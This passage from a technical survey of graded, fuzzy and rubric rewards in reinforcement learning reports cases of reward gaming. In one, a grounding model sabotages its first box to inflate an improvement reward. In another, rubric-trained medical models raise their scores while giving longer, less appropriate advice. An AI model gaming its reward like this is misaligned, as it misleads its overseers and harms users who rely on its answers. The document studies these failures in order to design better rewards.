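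On the easy course, all three rewards averaged a success rate above 95% at the last gate. On the medium course, all three exceeded 90%, and the non-fuzzy reward did slightly better than the others. The fuzzy rewards helped only on the hard course, where gate passing stabilised after about 100 training epochs, compared with about 150 for the non-fuzzy reward. The Mamdani version had the highest average success rate there, above 90%, and the smallest variation between seeds. Some runs with the non-fuzzy reward reached 95%, but others did much worse. The abstract reports an improvement of up to about 5%.

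This comparison is limited evidence for fuzzy logic itself because it changed three things at once. The fuzzy term took speed into account, which the distance term it replaced did not, rewarded being in a good state rather than moving towards one, and combined its inputs through fuzzy rules. An ordinary smooth formula of speed and distance would have been a better control.

Switching from rewarding progress to rewarding states creates a risk that a drone will hover slowly just in front of a gate, where it could collect close to the maximum fuzzy grade at every step. The potential-based term would give it no reward for staying put. The high success rates show that the trained drones did not learn to do this, presumably because the bonuses for passing gates were large enough.

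Şahin and colleagues also report that the Sugeno version earned the highest total reward on the hard course. These totals are hardly comparable because each version adds a different term to its total, so the success rates are the better measure.

### Using a fuzzy score to find faulty programs

A fuzzy reward can also be used to test a reinforcement-learning program for bugs. These are hard to detect because a program with a bug may still run, and poor results may only mean that the task is hard. *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that a working program should learn whatever behaviour its reward favours, even if that behaviour is pointless.

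One method for testing reinforcement learning programs generates ten random target policies, each of which assigns an ideal action to a few reference states. One membership function grades how close the current state is to the nearest reference state, and another grades how close the chosen action is to the ideal one. The product of the two grades is the compliance score, and the reward rises with it. The method then trains the program under test on each target policy and tracks the average compliance. Compliance should rise and, once it has converged, should not fall by more than 0.1 for five epochs in a row. If fewer than 70% of the target policies show this pattern, the method labels the program faulty.

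Zhang and colleagues planted bugs in a widely used library of learning algorithms. They compared the method with a team of five people, who watched animations of the agent and studied its reward and loss curves.

| Test environment | Faulty programs | Found by the fuzzy method | Found by the human team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (small grid) | 36 | 9 | 23 |
| Mountain Car (continuous control) | 20 | 10 | 8 |

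They conclude that the method is superior in complex environments, but their evidence is two extra bugs found in one environment, where the method still missed half of the bugs. Its false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The results table shows no false alarms, but the experiment included only five correct programs, and a method with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would pass all five about one time in twenty. The text also gives a precision of 0.91 for Frozen Lake, but every program the method labelled faulty in the table was faulty, which means a precision of 1.

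Some of the misses may come from the membership functions. The grade for the state drops to zero at half the smallest distance between two reference states, so it can be zero across large parts of the environment. A separate problem is that the formula in the text averages only over steps whose compliance exceeds a threshold, so a program that complies once in a hundred steps could score as well as one that always complies. The pseudocode instead selects steps by how close the state is to a reference state. This is more sensible because steps with a badly chosen action still lower the average.

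### Edit similarity for code patches

Many graded rewards use an existing similarity measure unchanged. The measure then acts as a membership function for "good answer", although nobody chose its slope or the range that earns full marks to suit the task.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B to repair bugs from public software projects. The model received a bug report and the relevant files, and wrote an edit. The reward was based on comparing this edit with the patch that the project's developers had accepted, because running each project's tests would have taken a lot of computation and many projects have no environment for running them. A malformed edit earned −1, and any other edit earned a similarity score from 0 to 1, computed with Python's SequenceMatcher. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number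 of characters in both texts, much like F1 for characters.

Suppose the developers' patch contains the line `if n >= limit:`. The tool gives these scores to three possible versions of the line.

| Line written by the model | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if n >= limit:` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `if n == limit:` | No, fails whenever n is above the limit | 0.93 |
| `if not n < limit:` | Yes | 0.77 |

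The wrong line scores higher than the correct line that is worded differently. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this weakness may keep the model from exploring other fixes that work equally well.

The similarity reward still led to better repairs than an exact-match reward. A second model, trained under the same conditions, received 1 for reproducing the developers' patch exactly and 0 for any other well-formed edit. Its reward stayed near zero until the end of training, since two programmers rarely write the same patch.

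The fully trained model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues, using a pipeline that generated and ranked many candidate patches. A simpler test gave the models the right files and one attempt. The original model wrote a well-formed edit for 12.2% of the issues and solved 5.4%, while the trained model reached 95.6% and 34.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning the format. When its edits were well-formed, the original model succeeded more often than the trained one, at 44% against 36%, although those few issues may have been easy ones. The penalty of −1 probably accounts for most of the gain in format, since the exact-match model learned the format about as well. But that model repaired fewer bugs, so the similarity score must have improved more than the format.

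Text similarity seems to be most misleading when it is low. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared this kind of similarity with a language model's judgement of whether two patches do the same thing, and the judgement led to better repairs. Text similarity below 0.5 gave unreliable guidance, which makes sense for code because two patches that share a third of their characters may have little in common beyond brackets and keywords. Reshaping the reward improved the results for text similarity but did not help with the language model's scores, which apparently remained informative at low values.

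*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using test results as the main reward for this kind of repair whenever tests are available, and similarity only as an auxiliary signal.

### Box overlap in images

Models that locate objects in images usually output a rectangular box. The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) uses the raw IoU as its accuracy reward, as did earlier work.

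IoU has some odd properties as a membership function. Its tolerance depends on the size of the object. If a box is 5 pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 0.90 for an object 100 pixels wide but 0.33 for one 10 pixels wide. Boxes that do not touch the object all earn 0, whether they miss it by a pixel or lie in the opposite corner of the image. IoU also has no flat top, so the learner has an incentive to match the last pixel of a box that a human annotator may have drawn slightly wrong. A box with twice the correct area around the whole object and a box with half the correct area inside it both earn 0.5, although these errors are not equivalent for a surgeon looking for the edge of a tumour.

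Small objects cause even more trouble when the reward is 1 above a fixed IoU and 0 below it. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) points out that when lesions are small and have blurred boundaries, every sampled box can fall below a threshold of 0.5. All the rewards are then 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. In *OPERA* (2026), which locates objects in video, the quality of the results varied by 32.3 points across three threshold settings.

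Using raw IoU as the reward gives the designer few choices to get wrong. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) trained a model to revise its boxes over several steps. A reward with six components and 15 adjustable parameters made training unstable, partly because the components cancelled one another out. Training was stable when the reward was the final box's IoU plus a small term for valid format.

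Rewarding improvement in an overlap score can create a bad incentive. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model proposed a first box and then a final one, and one version of the reward included a term for the increase in IoU from the first to the final box. After a while, the first box's IoU collapsed towards zero, because a worse start left more room for improvement. The full design measures improvement against a separate baseline computed before training, and also rewards the first box for its own accuracy.

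IoU also doesn't measure why a model placed a box where it did. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) first trained medical image models on written reasoning, then applied GRPO with a reward for IoU and format. In the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised average IoU over 9,630 test items by 0.37 points out of 100, but lowered it by 4.55 points on the task of finding a named structure or lesion across very different images. The paper suggests that IoU rewards overlap whether or not the model has identified the right finding, but it did not isolate this mechanism. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no clear decline on the same task, so the damage may depend on how well the model could recognise the findings before GRPO.

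## Combining several partial scores into one reward

A delivery robot may have to stop near a mark, arrive on time and avoid bumping into people. A designer can write a membership function for each requirement, but training needs one number per attempt. An aggregation rule combines the separate scores into that number, and it determines which weaknesses the learner is rewarded for fixing.

### Four rules for the same scores

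Suppose the robot scores 0.9 for position, 0.9 for punctuality and only 0.1 for avoiding bumps. The mean is 0.63. Fuzzy logic has several versions of "and", and all of them give this attempt far less. Zadeh's version takes the smallest score, while another multiplies the scores. The Łukasiewicz AND, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, starts from 1 and subtracts the shortfall of every criterion, stopping at 0:

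AND(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = max(0, *x*₁ + … + *xₙ* − (*n* − 1)).

The last two columns of the table show how much the reward rises if the robot improves a single score by 0.1.

| Rule | Reward | Gain from raising 0.1 to 0.2 | Gain from raising one 0.9 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Łukasiewicz AND | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

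With the mean, equal improvements in any score raise the reward equally, so training tends to favour the easiest one. The minimum rises only with fewer bumps, so two attempts that are equally bad on bumps get the same reward however much they differ otherwise. The product also favours the weakest criterion, here by nine to one, but when two scores are near zero, improving just one of them barely changes the reward. The Łukasiewicz AND stays at zero until the three scores add up to more than 2, after which the reward rises by the full amount of any improvement.

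*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same differences for programs that pass gradients through logical formulas. Flat regions also hurt policy-gradient training, because they produce wasted groups. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) reports that the derivatives of the Łukasiewicz AND with two inputs are zero on up to half of the possible score combinations. The flat region grows to five sixths of the combinations for three criteria and over 99% for five.

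The number of criteria also affects the reward itself. Ten criteria that each score 0.9 have a mean and a minimum of 0.9, but their product is 0.35 and their Łukasiewicz AND is 0. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) notes that the minimum is idempotent, meaning combining a score with itself leaves it unchanged. Accidentally listing a requirement twice therefore doesn't change the minimum, but it lowers the product and doubles the requirement's weight in the mean.

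Fuzzy OR suits requirements that can be met in more than one way, such as handing the parcel to the recipient or leaving it at reception. Zadeh's OR takes the larger score, and the Łukasiewicz OR adds the scores and caps the sum at 1. If the two options score 0.9 and 0.1, the robot can increase its reward under Zadeh's OR only by improving the first option or by raising the second above 0.9.

### Between the mean and the minimum

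A designer may want something less forgiving than the mean and less severe than the minimum. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, use the power mean,

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *xₙ*ᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, it passes through the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1 and approaches the minimum. The robot's three scores give 0.63, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.10 at these four points. Lower values of *p* let high scores make up for less of a low one. With two criteria and *p* = −2, a combined score of 0.5 guarantees that neither criterion is below 0.38, while an ordinary mean of 0.5 is possible with one criterion at 0. (The paper gives 0.38 as the guarantee for a combined score of 0.9, but its formula yields 0.83 there.)

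The same logic can rank priorities by raising the minimum of a less urgent score. In a simulated moon landing, the fuel score *x* becomes (*x* + 0.5) / 1.5. Even the worst fuel use then counts as 0.33, so the result of the AND depends mostly on the landing scores while they are lower than the fuel score.

They apply these formulas to each criterion's expected long-run score instead of to the scores at each step, which can change the result. If a robot alternates between two criteria, meeting exactly one at each step, the minimum at each step is 0, but the minimum of the two averages is 0.5. A requirement that must hold at every moment needs the step-by-step version.

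The usual reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is 1 plus its forward speed at each step, minus a small penalty for effort. El Mabsout and colleagues found that policies trained on such a sum often stood still, which scored about 1,000 points. They replaced the sum with an AND of forward speed for every limb and low effort, under which standing still scored 0.00004. After 48,000 training steps, their algorithm averaged 2,289 points on the usual reward when trained with the AND and 750 when trained without it.

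The new formula also dropped the fixed reward of 1 per step, so the AND was not the only change. But a plain mean of speed and low effort would still have given a motionless robot about half the maximum score, so the AND probably contributed. El Mabsout and colleagues also report that their algorithm reaches lower final performance when trained for a long time.

### Rubric rewards

Language-model training often involves many more criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions that have no simple answer key. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer. A judge then decided whether each criterion held, and the reward was the normalised weighted sum

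*R* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *wₖcₖ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₖ*),

where *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a pitfall had a weight of 0.9.

As an alternative to fixed weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10. This version had the strongest results overall, beating a judge that rated answers without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations. They write that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle". With a single overall score, the judge decides how to combine the criteria, so nobody can see how much each one contributes to the reward.

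Some rubrics give undesirable behaviour a negative weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an answer also earns the absolute weight of every fault it avoids, and its points are divided by the sum of all absolute weights. Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for advising urgent care, 4 for listing warning signs and −5 for recommending an unsafe drug. An empty answer then earns 5/15, or 0.33, and one that only recommends the drug earns 0. Another common formula subtracts the penalty, divides by the sum of the positive weights and clips negative results to 0. Both answers then score 0, so the clipping removes the incentive to prefer silence to dangerous advice. Without clipping, the two formulas would differ only by a shift and a change of scale for any one prompt, and GRPO would compute the same advantages from both.

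### How criteria compensate for one another

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a failed criterion by satisfying others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from a medical training set. A user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, restating that the pain followed an accident has 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury has 7. An answer that omits the warning signs loses 4.3% of the full reward but can gain 6.4% by meeting the two easier criteria.

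Changing the weights changes how much gain on one criterion is needed to offset a loss on another, but it doesn't prevent the offsetting. The stated weights may also differ from the effective ones. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that when a judge returns continuous scores, a criterion's influence on the expected reward equals its weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If the gap is 0.8 for one criterion and 0.2 for another, the first has four times as much influence at equal weights.

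Equalising the gaps made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge and correct labels available, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing a criterion's scores by a small gap magnifies their noise. Fan and colleagues had more success limiting how far any single criterion could separate two answers.

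Adding up scores can also mislead when one criterion only makes sense if another holds. For example, an answer might get credit for explaining a treatment although it never established the diagnosis. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and adjusts the criterion scores before adding them up. A person or model has to work out the dependencies for every rubric.

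### A policy that scores higher and answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how compensation affects a trained policy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts, using the weighted sum of 0/1 verdicts as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear.

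Averaged over three training seeds, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. After training, answers were almost four times as long as before. The policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

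An experiment with edited answers suggests why. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared the weighted sum with two rewards that group the criteria. The first gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The second, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names a fault that removes all credit for the group.

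| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, merely naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by less than a paraphrase raised it. Grouping removed the gain from naming, but deleting the key advice still didn't lower any of the rewards much. A plausible reason for the grouped rewards is that many groups had already failed, so the deletion couldn't lower their scores further.

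### Ruling out other explanations

Answer length doesn't seem to explain much of the loss in appropriateness. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. A strong KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original model, restored most of the appropriateness, but the policy then learned little, and its answers stayed close to the original model's in coverage and length.

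| Medical training, Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
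| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Language models scored both measures, so the results could depend on the choice of judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the figures above, and GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. With a judge related to the one used in training, appropriateness also fell, but by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy in 66% of the decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

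Changing how the criteria were grouped, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that aggregation matters, but weaker evidence that it is the whole cause. Appropriateness rose almost as much, to 34.2, when the weighted sum gained a single criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The researchers treat this result separately because the new criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check. It still suggests that part of the damage came from an incomplete rubric, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues explain a similar reversal.

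### What a group of criteria pays for

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion *i*. The expected weighted sum is

E[*R*] = (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *wₘpₘ*) / *W*,

where *W* is the total weight. Raising *pᵢ* by a small amount ε adds ε*wᵢ*/*W*, whatever else the answer contains. A correct triage decision and a reminder to drink water pay the same if their weights are equal, and the reminder is much easier to learn.

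Now put the criteria into groups, and pay a group's whole weight *W*ₖ only if all its criteria hold. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the group pays with a probability equal to the product of its *p* values. Raising *pᵢ* by ε raises this product by ε times the product of the other values, so the expected reward rises by

ε × (*W*ₖ / *W*) × (probability that the rest of the group holds).

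In an example with twelve equally weighted criteria in four groups of three, one group's criteria hold with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Under the weighted sum, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.0083 to the expected reward. With grouping, the same increase adds 0.020 for the weak criterion and only 0.002 for a strong one. Grouping therefore shifts the incentive toward improving the weak criterion, as the product rule did for the robot.

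The numbers have the same form as those in the earlier product table but a different meaning. Each verdict here is 0 or 1, and the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz AND all give the same result for such scores. The product appears only in the average over many answers. Criteria in real answers are also rarely independent, because good reasoning tends to satisfy several at once, so the formula only approximates the incentive.

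Training did not clearly confirm the predicted pull towards a group's last missing criterion. Groups missing only one criterion were completed more often than groups missing more, but this also happened under the weighted sum.

ProRubric reached a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8, better than the weighted sum on both, but its appropriateness remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. One reason is that it still adds up the scores of the two to five groups in each rubric, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. Its answers were also still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 80% of the decided pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 33%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, which could have biased its judgments.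 Regenerating the groups with another model changed appropriateness by less than two points, which makes such a bias less likely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians agreed with each other on average (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure), but a language model's score still doesn't test whether answers are clinically useful.

The table also gives little evidence for strict AND in particular. Partial credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, and so did one overall score without grouping. In all three designs, no single criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward.

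On a separate set of general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. It also achieved slightly broader coverage than ProRubric on research questions that reward exhaustive answers. When a task calls for a long list of relevant points, the designer may want strength on some to partly make up for weakness on others.

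### Requirements that extend over time

Robot tasks often have requirements about order and duration, such as keeping a pole upright throughout a run or reaching a goal at some point. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for expressing these requirements, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is usually either true or false for a given run, but *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a graded form, which gives each formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller degree of its two parts, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. "Always" takes the lowest degree over the steps of the run, and "eventually" takes the highest.

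Suppose a robot's closeness to its goal is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 over three steps, while its balance is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. "Eventually close" has degree 0.6, the highest closeness, and "always balanced" has degree 0.4, the lowest balance. Both together have degree 0.4, the smaller of the two. For "balanced until close", each step is treated as a possible arrival and scored as the smaller of the closeness at that step and the lowest balance before it. The degree is the highest of these scores, which is 0.6 at the second step, where closeness is 0.6 and the only earlier balance is 0.9.

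A reward monitor is a small program that tracks these minima and maxima during the run. After each step, it gives the learner a reward equal to the formula's current degree multiplied by a weight the designer chose, so the learner gets feedback long before it satisfies the formula completely.

Taking the minimum or maximum over a run creates odd incentives, because later steps can't undo an earlier extreme. Once the robot's balance has dropped to 0.4, "always balanced" can't rise above 0.4 in that run, so from then on a balance of 0.5 earns the same reward as a perfect one. "Eventually close" has the opposite weakness, since a robot that has been close can leave without losing reward. A designer can instead write "eventually always close", which on a finite run equals the closeness at the last step, because every stretch that continues to the end includes that step.

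In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, Adalat and Belardinelli give weight 2 to a formula for reaching a target position and weight 4 to the formula "always balanced". The degree of balance falls linearly from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 when it tilts 0.209 radians. If the rewards from separate formulas were simply added, a high score on one could still make up for a low score on another. To prevent this for safety formulas, the method keeps the reward at zero or at a fixed penalty for the rest of the run once the agent violates one.

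The experiments compared graded monitors with true/false monitors and with each environment's hand-written reward in 12 small test environments. Task completion (0 to 100%) is averaged over training episodes, so it also reflects how quickly the agent learned.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True/false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
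| CartPole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

The graded monitor beat the true/false monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, with the largest gains in Acrobot and Pendulum, where the agent controls a swinging arm. Some of the other gains were tiny. The graded monitor did worse in Frozen Lake, although the paper describes it as always matching or beating the alternative. The hand-written reward did best in nine environments. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that a true/false signal was often simpler to use on small grids, because a measured distance ignores obstacles and can draw the agent towards a wall. The completion measure may also somewhat favour graded monitors, because in CartPole it averages the same two degrees that the graded monitor used for training.

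### The cost of a strict AND

Combining many 0/1 criteria with AND produces another pass/fail reward and brings back the wasted groups that partial credit was meant to avoid. If an answer meets each of ten criteria with probability 0.8, independently, it meets all ten 11% of the time, and 40% of groups of eight answers contain no success. If the probability per criterion is 0.5, 99% of groups contain no success.

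In the single-group version of ProRubric, the rewards within a group were identical in 63% to 66% of groups. Its coverage was 1.5 points lower than that of the version with two to five groups, but its appropriateness was no worse, so the wasted groups did only modest damage in 300 steps.

A strict AND can also outperform partial credit. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) distinguishes an all-or-nothing reward, which requires an answer to satisfy every constraint in an instruction, from a fractional reward, which is the share of constraints satisfied. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared the two in training for instruction following. The average score was 58.1 with the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 with the fractional reward, and 55.7 with an equal mixture. *AdvancedIF* suggests that the all-or-nothing reward matches how benchmarks for this task count success, and that errors in judging individual criteria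 add noise to the fractional reward. The result is consistent with a policy that already produces some complete successes.

Strictness also means that one bad criterion can spoil the reward. If no good answer can meet a criterion, a strict AND gives every good answer 0. A weighted sum deducts the same amount from each of them, and the deduction cancels out when GRPO compares them. To catch such criteria, the rubric-writing instructions in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) require the reference answer to satisfy every item marked as essential, and any item it fails counts as an error in the rubric.

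## How the numbers given to grades decide which behaviour wins

Partial credit gives some reward for a half-finished answer, which would get none under a strict AND. The size of that reward determines how much risk of failure is worth taking for a chance of complete success.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a task has three possible outcomes. Failure earns *l*, a mediocre result earns *m* and success earns *h*, with *l* < *m* < *h*. A safe policy always gets the mediocre result. An ambitious policy succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise fails, so its expected reward is *qh* + (1 − *q*)*l*. This exceeds *m* only if

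*q* > (*m* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With grades of 0, 0.5 and 1, it is 0.5, which is why the steady and erratic policies tied in the earlier task with two requirements. The formula ranks policies for fixed cut-offs between grades, but it doesn't show how quickly training reaches the better policy.

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a language model to write programs and scored each program by what happened when they compiled and tested it. A program earned −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1 if it passed them all. Suppose the model can write a simple program that always runs but fails a test, or an elaborate one that either passes everything or crashes. The elaborate program has the higher expected reward if it works more often than

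(−0.3 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.19.

The break-even probability rises to 0.35 if the elaborate program might not compile, but it is 0 if the worst possible outcome is a failed test, because then trying the elaborate program can't lower the reward.

Le and colleagues also subtracted a baseline, the score of the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token. This shifts all scores for a problem equally, so the break-even probabilities stay the same. Their method then weights each token's update by a second network's estimate, so the figures above describe the scoring scale but only approximate its effect in training.

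The scale in halo-forge's *Graduated Rewards*, the documentation of an open-source tool for training code models, gives relatively more reward than CodeRL's to programs that don't work. A syntax error gets 0, a crash 0.6, a program that runs with the wrong output 0.7, partly correct output 0.8 and correct output 1. Under this scale, trying for a correct program instead of settling for one with the wrong output raises the expected reward if the chance of success is above 0.25 when failure means a crash, or above 0.7 when failure means a syntax error. An elaborate program that works half the time and otherwise doesn't compile therefore has a higher expected reward than a program with the wrong output under CodeRL's scale, but a lower one under halo-forge's.

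These break-even figures would apply to halo-forge's scale if the tool maximised expected reward, but it trains differently. halo-forge's *RAFT Training* explains that the tool discards all programs below a reward threshold (0.5 by default), sorts the rest by reward and trains on the top half. A grade therefore affects training only through its rank and whether it falls below the threshold. Raising the grade for wrong output from 0.7 to 0.75 would not change which programs the tool trains on.

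A designer can also choose the break-even probability first and calculate the reward from it. A designer who thinks a crash is worth risking only for at least an even chance of a working program should give failed tests −0.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.2 on CodeRL's scale, not −0.3. This also raises the break-even probability against a compile error from 0.35 to 0.6, so the designer has to check whether that figure is acceptable too. Decision theorists use similar questions about gambles to find out how much someone values intermediate outcomes. These questions are probably easier to answer than asking directly what a half-right program is worth, but the answer is still a judgement.

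### Which changes of scale matter

Weng (2012), in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, proves that multiplying all rewards by a positive factor and adding a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The factor multiplies every policy's expected total, and, if all runs have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to each total. If a run can end early, a positive constant added at every step favours policies that keep going, and a negative one favours policies that stop. Scores awarded once per attempt, such as CodeRL's, avoid this problem.

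A designer can therefore always set the worst grade to 0 and the best to 1, which makes the two programming scales easier to compare.

| Outcome | CodeRL | CodeRL, rescaled | halo-forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile (syntax error) | −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Runs but gives wrong output | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Suppose the best outcome is graded 1 and the worst 0. A policy that can be certain of an intermediate grade earns more on average by gambling between the best and worst outcomes only if its chance of the best outcome is higher than that grade. With a pass/fail reward, the choice of numbers doesn't change which policy is best, as long as success gets the higher one. This is an advantage of pass/fail rewards, but it doesn't help on tasks where the policy never succeeds.

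Other changes to the numbers can reverse the ranking of behaviours even if they keep the grades in order. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives a small example, illustrated here with a machine. The machine can run at normal speed for a small reward or at high speed for a large one. Running fast causes a breakdown half the time, and the repair takes one step and earns nothing. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

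| Reward for repair, normal speed, high speed | Value of always running normally | Value of always running fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 0, 9, 10 | 18 | 16 |

Both scales rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they lead to opposite policies. Running normally becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds 80% of the reward for running fast.

### GRPO can override the chosen numbers

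The break-even formula assumes that training follows expected reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can break this assumption. Suppose a policy nearly always plays safe, and a group of eight outputs contains one ambitious attempt. The attempt's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it succeeds and −√7 if it fails. The sizes of the designer's rewards cancel out because, in both cases, one output differs from seven equal ones. The attempt's average advantage is therefore positive only if it succeeds more than half the time.

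On CodeRL's scale, an attempt with a 30% chance of producing a correct program and a 70% chance of crashing has an expected reward of −0.12, which is better than the −0.3 for a program that always fails its tests. RLOO gives the riskier attempt an average advantage of +0.18 in this group, which equals the difference between those two rewards. GRPO gives it −1.06, so it discourages an attempt that the reward was supposed to encourage.

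The numbers given to grades regain some influence in groups that contain both a successful and a failed ambitious attempt, but such groups are rare until the policy makes ambitious attempts fairly often.

### Rewards with an order but no numbers

Sometimes a designer is confident only about the order of the outcomes. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the example of a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Any three numbers assigned to these outcomes imply how many cures make up for one death, and many people would rather not state such a rate. Several methods try to rank policies using only the order of the grades.

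Weng's 2011 method compares each policy with a reference chosen by the designer. In one of his examples, a robot crosses hostile terrain whose zones are safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous. The designer picks an acceptable path as the reference. A policy's value is then the probability that a randomly chosen step of its run is at least as safe as a randomly chosen step of the reference path. (Steps can also be discounted by how late they come.)

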